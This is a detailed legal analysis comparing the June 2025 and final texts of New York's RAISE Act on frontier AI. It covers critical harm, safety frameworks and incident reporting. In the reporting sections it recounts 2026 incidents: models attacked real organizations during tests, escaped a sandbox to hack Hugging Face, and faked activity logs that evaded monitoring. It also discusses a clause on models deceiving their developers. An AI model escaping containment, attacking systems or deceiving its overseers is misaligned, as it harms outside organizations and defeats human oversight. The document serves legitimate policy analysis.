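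The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government mainly concerns military and intelligence work. A lawful strike planned with a frontier model would not count, however many people it killed. Unlawful federal activity would still count, but a state attorney general would have to establish that it was unlawful. The first print of New York's bill instead suspended the bill's duties where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, but that clause was gone by June.

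The last exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. The exclusion could still help a developer whose model wrote the emails for an attack in which separate malware did the damage.

California added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and lost equity late in the passage of SB 53. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists them, along with the higher revenue threshold, as concessions to opponents.

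### Three cases under both texts

No court has applied either definition, so these results are readings of the wording. They assume that the developer and its model are covered.

**An attack that kills 70.** A terrorist uses expert help from a model to make a biological weapon that kills 70 people and seriously injures nobody else. The June bill would not have counted this as critical harm, because it required 100 casualties. The final text does count it, provided the risk was foreseeable and the help went beyond public information. The casualty threshold matters here because there are no other serious injuries, which is unlikely. Both texts add deaths and serious injuries together, so with 30 serious injuries the attack would also have reached the June bill's threshold, though it would still have had to satisfy that bill's rule on human attackers. Neither text covers a mass shooting that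 a person planned with a model's help, however many people die, because it involves neither a listed weapon nor an autonomous model.

If an AI agent ran a thousand scams over a year without meaningful human involvement, taking an average of $1.2 million each time, the losses would total $1.2 billion. Under the June bill, that total would probably have counted as critical harm, because this kind of fraud is a crime that requires intent and the bill set no limit on adding up losses. If a criminal had started the agent, the developer could have invoked the rule on human attackers.

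The final text lists theft by false pretense, but the loss has to arise from a single incident, so the thousand frauds are probably not covered. The attorney general could argue that one agent carrying out one plan is one incident, but California's drafting history suggests otherwise. In July 2025, SB 53 covered losses from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the last five words were gone by September. A New York judge need not follow California's history, but the deletion suggests that the drafters of "single incident" understood it to exclude long-running schemes. A single piece of malicious software that spread to a thousand companies overnight would be much easier to count as one incident.

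**Non-expert help to a human attacker.** A person uses a model's help, at the level of a school science class, to make a chemical weapon and kill 120 people. The final text does not cover this because the help was not expert-level and the model neither acted alone nor evaded anyone's control. The June bill covered any use of a chemical weapon, but only if the developer's activities materially enabled the attack and met the three conditions on human attackers. It might have applied if the attacker could not have succeeded without the model, subject to the difficulty over "probable consequence", but not if he could easily have found the same help elsewhere.

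With expert help, by contrast, the final text covers the attack fairly easily, while the June bill would still have required proof that the attacker's conduct was a probable consequence of the release.

### Where the definition widened and where it narrowed

The amendments widened the law by lowering the casualty threshold, adding development and loss of control, and loosening the causal test. They narrowed it through the single-incident requirement, the short list of crimes, the stricter test for autonomy, the expert-level condition, the equity rule and the exclusions. Gluck's view that California's definition is broader than the June bill's is right for the scenario that dominates debate about frontier AI, in which a model gives a human attacker expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, but wrong for losses that build up through many separate crimes. Removing the three conditions on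 human attackers probably widened the definition most, and the single-incident requirement probably narrowed it most.

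## The deleted ban on unsafe releases and the duties that replaced it

Two rules in the June bill used its definition of critical harm to limit what a company could do, whatever its own documents allowed. The final text has neither rule. Instead, large frontier developers must follow documents they write themselves.

### The two rules and the protocol behind them

Under the June bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of ...". Before deploying one, it also had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company could therefore release a dangerous model only after reducing the risk to a reasonable level, for example by blocking questions about pathogens. If no safeguard was good enough, it had to hold the model back. The attorney general could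 sue over the risk alone, before any harm occurred, and could ask a court to stop the release as well as impose a fine.

In the June bill, deploying a model included a developer's own use of it, except for training, testing or complying with the law. A company that kept a dangerous model off the market but used it to run its own computer systems would still have had to obey both rules. In the final text, deploying a model means making it available to someone else.

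The safety and security protocol also had to describe "reasonable" protections, including cybersecurity against sophisticated attackers, that would "appropriately reduce" the risk if they worked. It had to detail how the company would test for unreasonable risk. The tests had to consider whether the model could evade control, and whether someone could misuse it, modify it, run it with more computing power or build another frontier model with it. A company could have been sued for publishing a protocol that fell short of this standard. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cited the standard as one way New York's bill went further than SB 53.

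The amendments also removed three supporting duties:

- A large developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It did not have to publish them or give outsiders the model.
- On request, it had to show the protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, redacting only what federal law required. The state could thus have read trade secrets that the company had removed from the public copy.
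- It had to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The final text asks for contact people who can answer the state's questions, but they need not be senior or have any authority over safety.

### Ten subjects and no required result

The main replacement is the frontier AI framework. Under the final text, in the New York State Senate's print, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes in detail how it handles ten subjects:

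1. Building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them.
3. Applying mitigations, or measures to reduce the risk, based on those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.
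5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Governing the company internally so that it carries out these processes.
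10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The list covers some matters that the June protocol could have left out, such as third-party assessment and incident response. But all ten subjects are processes, and the company chooses the levels of the thresholds it must set. It must review its test results before a release, but the final text doesn't specify which results should prevent the release. Gluck notes that neither New York's final text nor SB 53 explicitly requires any specific test. A company that uses no outside assessors can probably comply by explaining that choice, since its transparency report must give only "the extent to which" third-party evaluators were involved.

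The amendments weakened the required content of developers' safety plans, but not the duty to follow them. The June bill required developers to "implement" their protocols. The governor's redline copied SB 53, which requires developers to comply with their frameworks, and the final text backs that duty with a fine. The final wording is, if anything, clearer, because the June bill never used the word "comply" for this duty. But a framework doesn't have to be reasonable or reduce the risk by any particular amount. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect about the redline, was therefore only half right to describe the change as one from a protocol that developers had to comply with to a framework that describes a general approach.

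Both texts require a review every year. The June bill required developers to account for new capabilities and industry best practices and to publish any material change, but it set no deadline for publication. Under the final text, a company must publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, along with a justification. The public will get reasons that the June bill didn't require, but possibly a month after the company starts following the new version.

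### "Handles" and "in detail"

New York's list is nearly identical to the one in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. It differs mainly in using "handles" instead of "approaches" and adding "in detail". The bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, negotiated both changes. Their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists the requirement for detail among the protections that go beyond California's.

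Gluck thinks the choice of verb may make no practical difference, though "handles" could put slightly more emphasis on what a company actually does. A framework that satisfies one verb would probably satisfy the other. Her comparison omits the words "in detail", which are more likely to matter. The attorney general can fine a large company for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with a single vague sentence on protecting model weights is easier to challenge if the law requires detail. The June bill required detail only for the testing procedure, while the final text requires it for all ten subjects.

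A company that publishes one framework for both New York and California will have to write it to New York's standard, so Californians may benefit too. However, a very detailed framework can still describe a weak policy.

### What the public and the state will learn

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can put this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Under the June bill, a company could have kept its test results to itself as long as it recorded them, so the final text requires more openness in this respect. However, a summary may not be detailed enough for anyone to repeat the tests.

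A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for models it uses only in-house. The framework does cover these models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, and large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company can ask for a different reasonable schedule, but the state office has to agree to it, whereas in California the company specifies the schedule itself. The summaries are confidential and exempt from New York's public-records law, so Gluck's comparison is wrong to treat them as part of the published report.

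Internal use is becoming a larger part of the risk because developers rely on their own models for research and coding before anyone outside has access. The June bill would have let the state challenge a dangerous internal use in court, but the state might never have learned of it. Under the final text, the state will get regular reports but has no power to order a company to stop. Companies only have to summarize assessments they carry out, so a company that carried out none in a quarter would have nothing to report, though it might then be breaking its own framework.

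The rule on misleading statements became stricter in most respects. The June bill banned false or materially misleading statements and omissions only if the developer made them knowingly, and only in or about the documents the bill required. The final text covers any materially false or misleading statement by a developer about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. It would clearly apply if an executive told a television interviewer that a model could not help with weapons when the company's tests showed that it could. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false. The company has a defense if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. The final text does not mention omissions, although leaving out a crucial fact can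 make a statement misleading.

Both texts let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and public safety. The final text adds cybersecurity and national security as grounds, and drops the June bill's ground of employee and customer privacy. It also requires a company to describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redactions. The company must keep the unredacted version for five years. The June bill required no explanation, but it let the state check the redactions by reading the protocol nearly in full. The final text gives no official an automatic right to see the unredacted framework.

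### A model that fails its developer's own test

Suppose a company that both texts cover in full tests whether its new model can help people without scientific training plan a biological attack. Before the test, the company set a limit on how much help was acceptable. Volunteers who use the model do far better than those who don't, and the result is well over the limit. The company still wants to release the model because a rival is about to release a similar one.

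The ban in the June bill does not mention tests, so releasing a model that had failed its developer's own tests would not in itself have broken the law. Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, described the ban as covering models that companies' "own tests find would unreasonably risk catastrophic harms", and Transformer described it similarly. But a court would have had to assess the risk itself. A company could not have made a dangerous model lawful by giving it an easy test, and a company whose model exceeded its own very cautious limit might still have been free to release it.

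In this example, the test result would have been strong evidence against the company, and the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. She would not have been certain to win, because the bill's definition of critical harm included a strict rule on human attackers. Under that rule, she would also have had to argue that an attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model.

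Under the final text, whether a company can release a model that tests over the risk limit depends on what the company has promised. If its framework commits it to withholding any such model until safeguards bring the risk down, releasing the model breaks the framework. The attorney general can then seek a fine, but the final text does not provide for a court order to stop the release. If the framework commits the company only to having senior managers weigh the test results against the benefits of release and the actions of competitors, the company can release the model once they have done so. It must publish a summary of the bad result at the same time.

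Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an ...*, warned in December 2025 that the redline would not prevent a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests. The final text would not prevent it either if the company's framework is loose, but the release would be illegal if the company had firmly committed not to release such a model.

| What the company does | June bill | Final text, framework promises to withhold | Final text, no such promise |
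|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model unchanged | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Illegal | Legal |
| Releases it with safeguards that bring the risk down | Legal if the remaining risk is reasonable | Legal if the framework's conditions are met | Legal |
| Uses it in-house for ordinary work | Illegal if that creates an unreasonable risk | Depends on whether the promise covers internal use | Legal, but the state must get a summary of any risk assessment |
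| Releases it without publishing a summary of the test result | No separate violation | Illegal, unless a ground for redaction applies | Illegal, unless a ground for redaction applies |

The company with the firm commitment could also change its framework before the release. The final text doesn't require a waiting period. Read literally, it would let the company drop the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework with its justification four weeks later. The transparency report due on Tuesday would make this awkward, because it has to summarize the steps the company took to fulfill the framework. If the company left the old promise on its website and implied that it was still in force, it could also break the rule on misleading statements. But a company that openly announced the change on Monday would avoid both problems.

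The final text does not expressly require developers to warn the public about a dangerous model, although City & State New York reported at the time of the signing that they would only have to provide a warning as part of their safety plan. The closest requirement is the summary of test results, from which readers would have to judge the danger themselves. The final text does forbid large developers to operate without registering with the state, but that rule does not depend on how dangerous their models are.

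### Was "unreasonable risk" too vague?

In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), Bores said he had sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and received several rounds of suggested edits. The ban was still in the bill when it passed in June 2025, and by then both lawyers and industry had objected to the ban.

In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, Frazier (2025) asked how a laboratory could establish before release that a model created an unreasonable risk, when models can develop unexpected abilities and interact unpredictably with one another. He expected companies to respond with ever-longer testing reports that might amount to "accountability theatre". He also feared a "liability lottery" in the courts, because state judges often have little training in AI and later courts might feel bound by the first few decisions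 even if those rested on a misunderstanding of the technology.

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, also objected that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard. A company might learn what the law required only when the attorney general sued, he argued in *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025), published on the Disruptive Competition Project's industry-run site. But he saw a strong case for specific duties, such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and filtering users' requests for help with bombs.

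The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticized the bill for containing no examples, metrics or probability thresholds, and concluded that the attorney general would decide what was unreasonable. That overstates her power, since a judge would have decided any case she brought. Still, the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's plans long before a trial. In a summary on JD Supra, a law firm expected regulation or litigation to settle what "unreasonable" meant. The June bill gave no agency the power to write regulations, so the courts would have had to define the term.

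Supporters answered that courts routinely apply such standards. Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, argued that "unreasonable risk" is well understood in existing law and that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. Bores compared the bill to New York's data-security law, which requires businesses to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data and has been successfully enforced by the attorney general. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", and that many laws raise the same issue.

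The closest familiar standard is negligence. Roughly, a court asks whether the expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) was greater than the cost of preventing it. Suppose releasing a model without safeguards could lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and effective safeguards would cost $20 million. If each life counts as $10 million, a round figure slightly below those federal agencies use, the attack would do $10 billion of harm. If the release adds a 1-in-100 chance of the attack, the expected harm is $100 million, and skipping the safeguards is clearly unreasonable. If it adds a 1-in-10,000 chance, the expected harm is only $1 million, less than the safeguards cost. Competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability for a new model.

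The critics were right that many cases would have been hard to judge. Data breaches are common enough that companies and courts have learned what adequate protection looks like, but there is no such record for catastrophes involving AI, so the comparison with data security is limited. Still, some extreme cases would have been clear. A company that found its model could guide a beginner through making a weapon, and released it with no safeguards, would have struggled to argue that the risk was reasonable. The final text also requires companies to describe how they review assessments of catastrophic risk when deciding whether to deploy a model. That requirement makes sense only if companies can assess such risk in advance. If an assessment is good enough to inform the decision to deploy, it could have supported a ban in the worst cases.

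The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, had a more specific complaint. It told legislative leaders that a company that publishes a model's weights can't control what others do with it, and that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on large open-source releases in New York. Encode replied that the cybersecurity rules applied only to models within the developer's control. That doesn't answer the complaint, because the ban on unsafe releases also applied to open models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back, so the ban would have been harder to satisfy for open models with dangerous abilities. That was a real burden, but it fairly reflected the danger. The ban would have had little effect on open models without such abilities.

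Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a separate test of reasonableness. He was describing an earlier version of the bill. The legislature later dropped the audit, so there was no outside certification for the ban to duplicate.

### Promises without a minimum

The best argument for the ban is that a minimum standard binding all competing companies removes some of the pressure to cut safety testing. In an example from Bores, one company spends six months on safety testing while another spends three and launches first. The slower company loses customers and cuts its own testing the next time.

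Disclosure can help, since customers, journalists and investors may punish a company that publishes a bad result. But the final text does little to correct the imbalance that Bores describes, and may make it slightly worse. A company that firmly promises to withhold dangerous models can be fined for breaking that promise, while a rival that promises only to think carefully faces much less risk of a fine. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep commitments weak. The June bill had a different problem. A failed test could have become evidence in a lawsuit, which might have discouraged companies from testing thoroughly. The bill's requirement for a detailed testing procedure would have reduced that problem, though probably not eliminated it.

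The legislature could have answered much of the vagueness objection and still kept a minimum standard. It could have required every framework to name a level of dangerous capability above which the company would not release a model without specified safeguards. Neither version of the act contains this rule, which would have let companies know in advance what they had to do and required each of them to make a commitment.

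Supporters sometimes played down the ban. Bores told Tech Brew the bill was "light-touch" regulation that amounted to telling a company, "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it." That describes the final text better than the bill he was defending, which also banned unsafe releases.

An unreasonable risk can still have legal consequences in New York because the final text leaves other law in place. Victims of a disaster could sue a developer for ordinary negligence, but only after the harm had happened. The legislature's opening findings also mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no section of the article requires it.

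The state may yet restore some requirement for safeguards. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the governor had said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The final text lets the new office write rules to implement the act, but no provision of the act requires a particular safeguard, so a mandatory kill switch would probably need a new law.

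## Which incidents must be reported within 72 hours

Both versions of the RAISE Act require developers to report certain incidents to the state. The amendments kept the June bill's 72-hour deadline, which the governor had tried to lengthen, but replaced the list of incidents it covers. The new list omits most incidents in which nobody has yet been harmed.

### When the clock starts

The June bill gave large developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident", and the redline would have extended this to the 15 days that SB 53 allows. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls the deadline one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The compromise restored the 72-hour deadline (eWEEK, *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*). *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 995-B* (Public.Law) already gave local governments 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident once they reasonably believe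 it has occurred. The Department of Financial Services (DFS), which will receive the AI reports, has had a 72-hour rule for banks and insurers for years.

Under the final text, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger comes almost word for word from the June bill. The governor's approval message, in the passage that Berman and Oberfield quote, mentioned only a determination. With that trigger alone, a company could have delayed the deadline by waiting to make a determination. The final text joins the two triggers with "or" and does not state which governs, but it must be the earlier one, since the second trigger would otherwise have no effect.

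Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday an engineer reads logs strongly suggesting that a model escaped its operator's control at a factory and injured a worker. The report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the company's investigators don't confirm the incident until Friday, because the logs are enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred. The deadline is the same if the engineer's managers doubt the logs but a reasonable person would believe them. The first report can be short, and the developer may amend it later, but the final text doesn't require an update.

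The 72 hours start when the developer learns of an incident, not when it occurs. Neither version of the act requires a developer to search for incidents, so a company with poor monitoring could learn of one months late, or never, without missing the deadline. However, a large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, and follow that process.

The final text also has a 24-hour rule, taken from SB 53, that the June bill lacked. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering the risk. The rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. If thieves copied a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital the next morning, lives would be in danger, but neither the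 24-hour rule nor the 72-hour rule would apply because the theft would not yet have injured anyone.

It is also unclear whether the 24-hour disclosure replaces the report to DFS. The 72-hour rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that developers report urgent cases only to the emergency authority, or that they must also report them to DFS within 72 hours. Filing both reports is the safe course.

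### From safety incidents to critical safety incidents

The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), in the version that passed both houses, defined reportable incidents to include any known case of critical harm. It also included four kinds of lesser event, even if nobody was injured, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that the definition could include events that "haven't yet led to harm".

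*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that the final text's definition of "critical safety incident" comes from SB 53. The definition has four categories, three of which require harm.

| Event | June bill | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster on the scale the law is about | Reportable | Reportable |
| Theft, leak or unauthorized access involving model weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured; an accidental leak is not listed |
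| A model acting on its own | Same condition | Reportable as loss of control, only if someone dies or is injured |
| A critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Same condition | Not listed |
| Unauthorized use of a model | Same condition | Not listed |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Not listed by name, but often within the categories above | Reportable without injury, under conditions |

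The change matters most for stolen weights. A thief with a copy can run the model indefinitely without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Under the June bill, a company with a dangerous model would have had to report the theft to the state within 72 hours. Under the final text, it doesn't have to report the theft until someone is killed or injured as a result. The company may have no way of knowing when that happens, because it can't see what the thief does with the copy. An attack abroad might never be traced to the stolen model, so this category may produce few reports even when people are killed or injured.

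The final text also misses attacks that fail to reach the scale their planners intended. Suppose a group uses a model's expert help to release a chemical weapon in a crowded station, hoping to kill hundreds, and kills 12. Developers forbid such use, so the June bill would have covered it as unauthorized use that came close to causing mass casualties. Nobody stole the model's weights and the model stayed under control, so the only category in the final text that might apply is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The more natural reading is that such a risk materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties, though one could argue that the attack carried a risk of that many and that the 12 deaths resulted from it.

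The new definition is broader in one respect, because weight theft or loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. If a model running warehouse machinery escaped its operator's control and broke a worker's arm, the developer would have to report it. The June bill would have required a report only if the accident also showed an increased risk of critical harm.

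One argument for narrowing the June definition was that it set no minimum for the increase in risk, and AI agents often take steps that nobody requested. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached the internet. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million, and a second review of those found only four serious cases. A developer unsure of the standard might have sent the state many trivial reports, or decided that almost nothing counted. But each report would have been easy to write, since the bill required only the date, the reason the event qualified and a short description.

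The state also depends most on developers for reports of harmless events. If a model contributes to a fatal accident, police and hospitals will know about the deaths, though perhaps not about the model. If someone steals the weights and nothing visible follows, only the company may know. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The injury requirement is hardest to justify for weight theft, because theft is a distinct event that a developer can recognize without applying a vague standard of risk.

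### The deception clause

Lapowsky reported in December 2025 that the redline would require disclosure "only after the harm has occurred". That is true of three of the four categories of incident in SB 53's definition, which the redline used and the final text kept. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it requires no death, injury or loss.

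Suppose a company uses a frontier model in-house for programming. The model disables the software that monitors it and writes false entries so that the staff won't notice, then starts copying files it has no permission to use. The company discovers this before any damage occurs. It would still have to file a report if the episode met two conditions:

- The deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often set up tests in which a model has a chance to cheat, and they don't have to report each one in which it does.
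- The deception happened in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that falsely claimed to have run a test, to finish a routine task sooner, would probably not meet this condition.

The clause covers only deception aimed at the developer. This is a serious danger, since a model that can deceive its developer can undermine every other safeguard. The clause does not cover a model that deceives only customers, outside testers or the public, or one that openly ignores its instructions.

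Gluck makes the opposite mistake in the comparison she wrote after the signing. She lists "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, a phrase from the June bill, as a current New York requirement and concludes that developers must act even without confirmed harm. Under the final text, deception is the only type of incident that developers must report on the basis of increased risk.

### The 2026 incidents under both texts

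Several events in the summer of 2026 make good test cases. Neither text was in force when they came to light, and no court or New York agency has ruled on them, so the results below are one reading of the wording. The results also assume that the models involved were frontier models, which is uncertain for some of them. Kaplan's December 2026 post put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 operations, and the final text requires no reports about models below that threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, but Gluck notes that New York left that provision out.

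Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. Each model was told to attack a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A later search found a fourth case, from January. In the most worrying case, the model Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

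Under the June bill, at least the Mythos 5 case was probably reportable. The test environment should have been sealed and was not, which looks like a critical failure of technical controls. The models also attacked organizations that nobody had chosen as targets, although Anthropic could have replied that it had asked them to carry out an attack. It is harder to say whether this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic stressed that the models never strayed from the exercise and that its released products have safeguards these tests lacked. But it also wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such failures could be. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such findings would have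 made it hard to claim that the risk had not increased.

Anthropic began its review on Thursday, July 23, and identified the three incidents the next day. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by Monday, July 27, the day Anthropic notified the affected organizations and three days before it told the public. A 15-day deadline would have required one by August 8. Even under the 72-hour deadline, the state would have learned of the earliest incident, which dated from April, about three months after it happened.

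Under the final text, Anthropic probably would not have had to report any of the four incidents. None of the accounts mentions a death or injury, the models' weights were not moved, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause also seems not to apply, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. Some of its evidence points the other way. Mythos 5 insisted in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that this would have caused one type of monitor to overlook the attack. Analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. But the clause covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" the developer's monitoring, so biased reasoning that happens to mislead a monitor is not enough.

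In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. A developer may need weeks to establish whether a model was deceiving it, and whether the event is reportable depends on the developer's own evidence. The reasonable-belief trigger helps because the company can't wait for a final answer before reporting.

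The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate case. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 during a routine test and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances, involving Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says AISI knew of no real-world harm. In the most serious instance, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI followed up in October with a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in that instance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so this was less clearly a failure of controls than Anthropic's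 own cases, though it was a clearer example of a model doing what no user had requested. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI said the activity was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The June bill would probably have required a report of at least the most serious instance.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to file those reports, because both texts require a model's developer to report, not whoever is testing it. Their 72 hours would have started when they learned enough about the events, and no later than August 4, when AISI made them public. The test's location in Britain would not have mattered, because both texts apply to models that operate in New York, wherever an incident occurs.

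Under the final text, the UK case was probably not reportable either. AISI mentioned "potentially deceptive behaviours", but the clause covers only deception of the developer, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ran the test.

OpenAI's incident comes closest to the final text's definition. Its models escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 10, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reports. New York copied California's definition, so this statement is the nearest thing to an official reading of New York's final text.

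SB 53 mentions evaluations only in its deception clause, which excludes only those designed to elicit deception. If a model injured someone during a test of hacking ability, the developer would still have to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says, as part of its explanation, that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

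In late August, after the official had spoken, the AI research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, they deceived the developer outside a test designed to produce deception. The remaining question would be whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is at least some evidence that a similar group could do far more damage. California's emergency office has not changed its position, and told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But DFS doesn't have to follow California's reading, and a cautious company in OpenAI's position would file a report in New York.

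That incident also shows why the deadline's second trigger matters. OpenAI disclosed the hack on July 21 but has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Under either version of the RAISE Act, the state could have asked whether the facts known in May already supported a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wants the law to cover models in training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would cover the Hugging Face hack and at least some of Anthropic's cases, whether or not anyone was injured, but it would not cover stolen weights.

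### Who reports and who can read the reports

The June bill required large developers to report, and the amendments extended that duty to every frontier developer, including companies with little revenue. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The office that receives the reports must review those from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Public reports could be valuable because automated monitoring misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

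The June bill sent reports to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The final text, as the New York State Senate printed it, sends them to the new office within DFS. That office may share a report with other government bodies and must "consider" sending it to the attorney general. The attorney general, who can sue over violations, and the division, which would help respond to an emergency, therefore no longer get automatic notice of incidents. In return, a single office will see all the reports and can compare them.

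The required contents of the reports have hardly changed. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the codified reporting section, requires the same three items as the June bill and adds a fourth, whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The office can ask for more by rule, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) specifically mentions information after an incident. Such a rule could make up for the lack of a duty to update the first report.

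The final text exempts incident reports from New York's public-records law, even after the office sends them to another agency. The June bill had no such clause, so if a journalist had requested a report, the state would have had to rely on the law's general exemptions to withhold any of it. Local governments' cybersecurity reports have the same protection. Confidentiality helps because companies will write more frankly if competitors can't read their reports, and because a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker.

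The public will get much less information. From 2028, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. Since only a handful of companies train frontier models, the office may have to leave out most useful details to keep them anonymous. The exemption removes the public's right to demand a report, but it does not expressly forbid the state from issuing a warning. A company can also publish its own account. In 2026, the public learned of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies chose to disclose them.

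The exemption also covers the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large frontier developers send to the state, but it appears to cite the wrong section. It describes the summaries as reports under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, since no other document fits the description.

### Complying through a federal rule

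The final text gives developers another way to meet the reporting duty, which the June bill did not offer. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to New York's, or stricter. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to New York. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office, then follows that standard in place of New York's 72-hour and 24-hour rules. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, has a similar provision.

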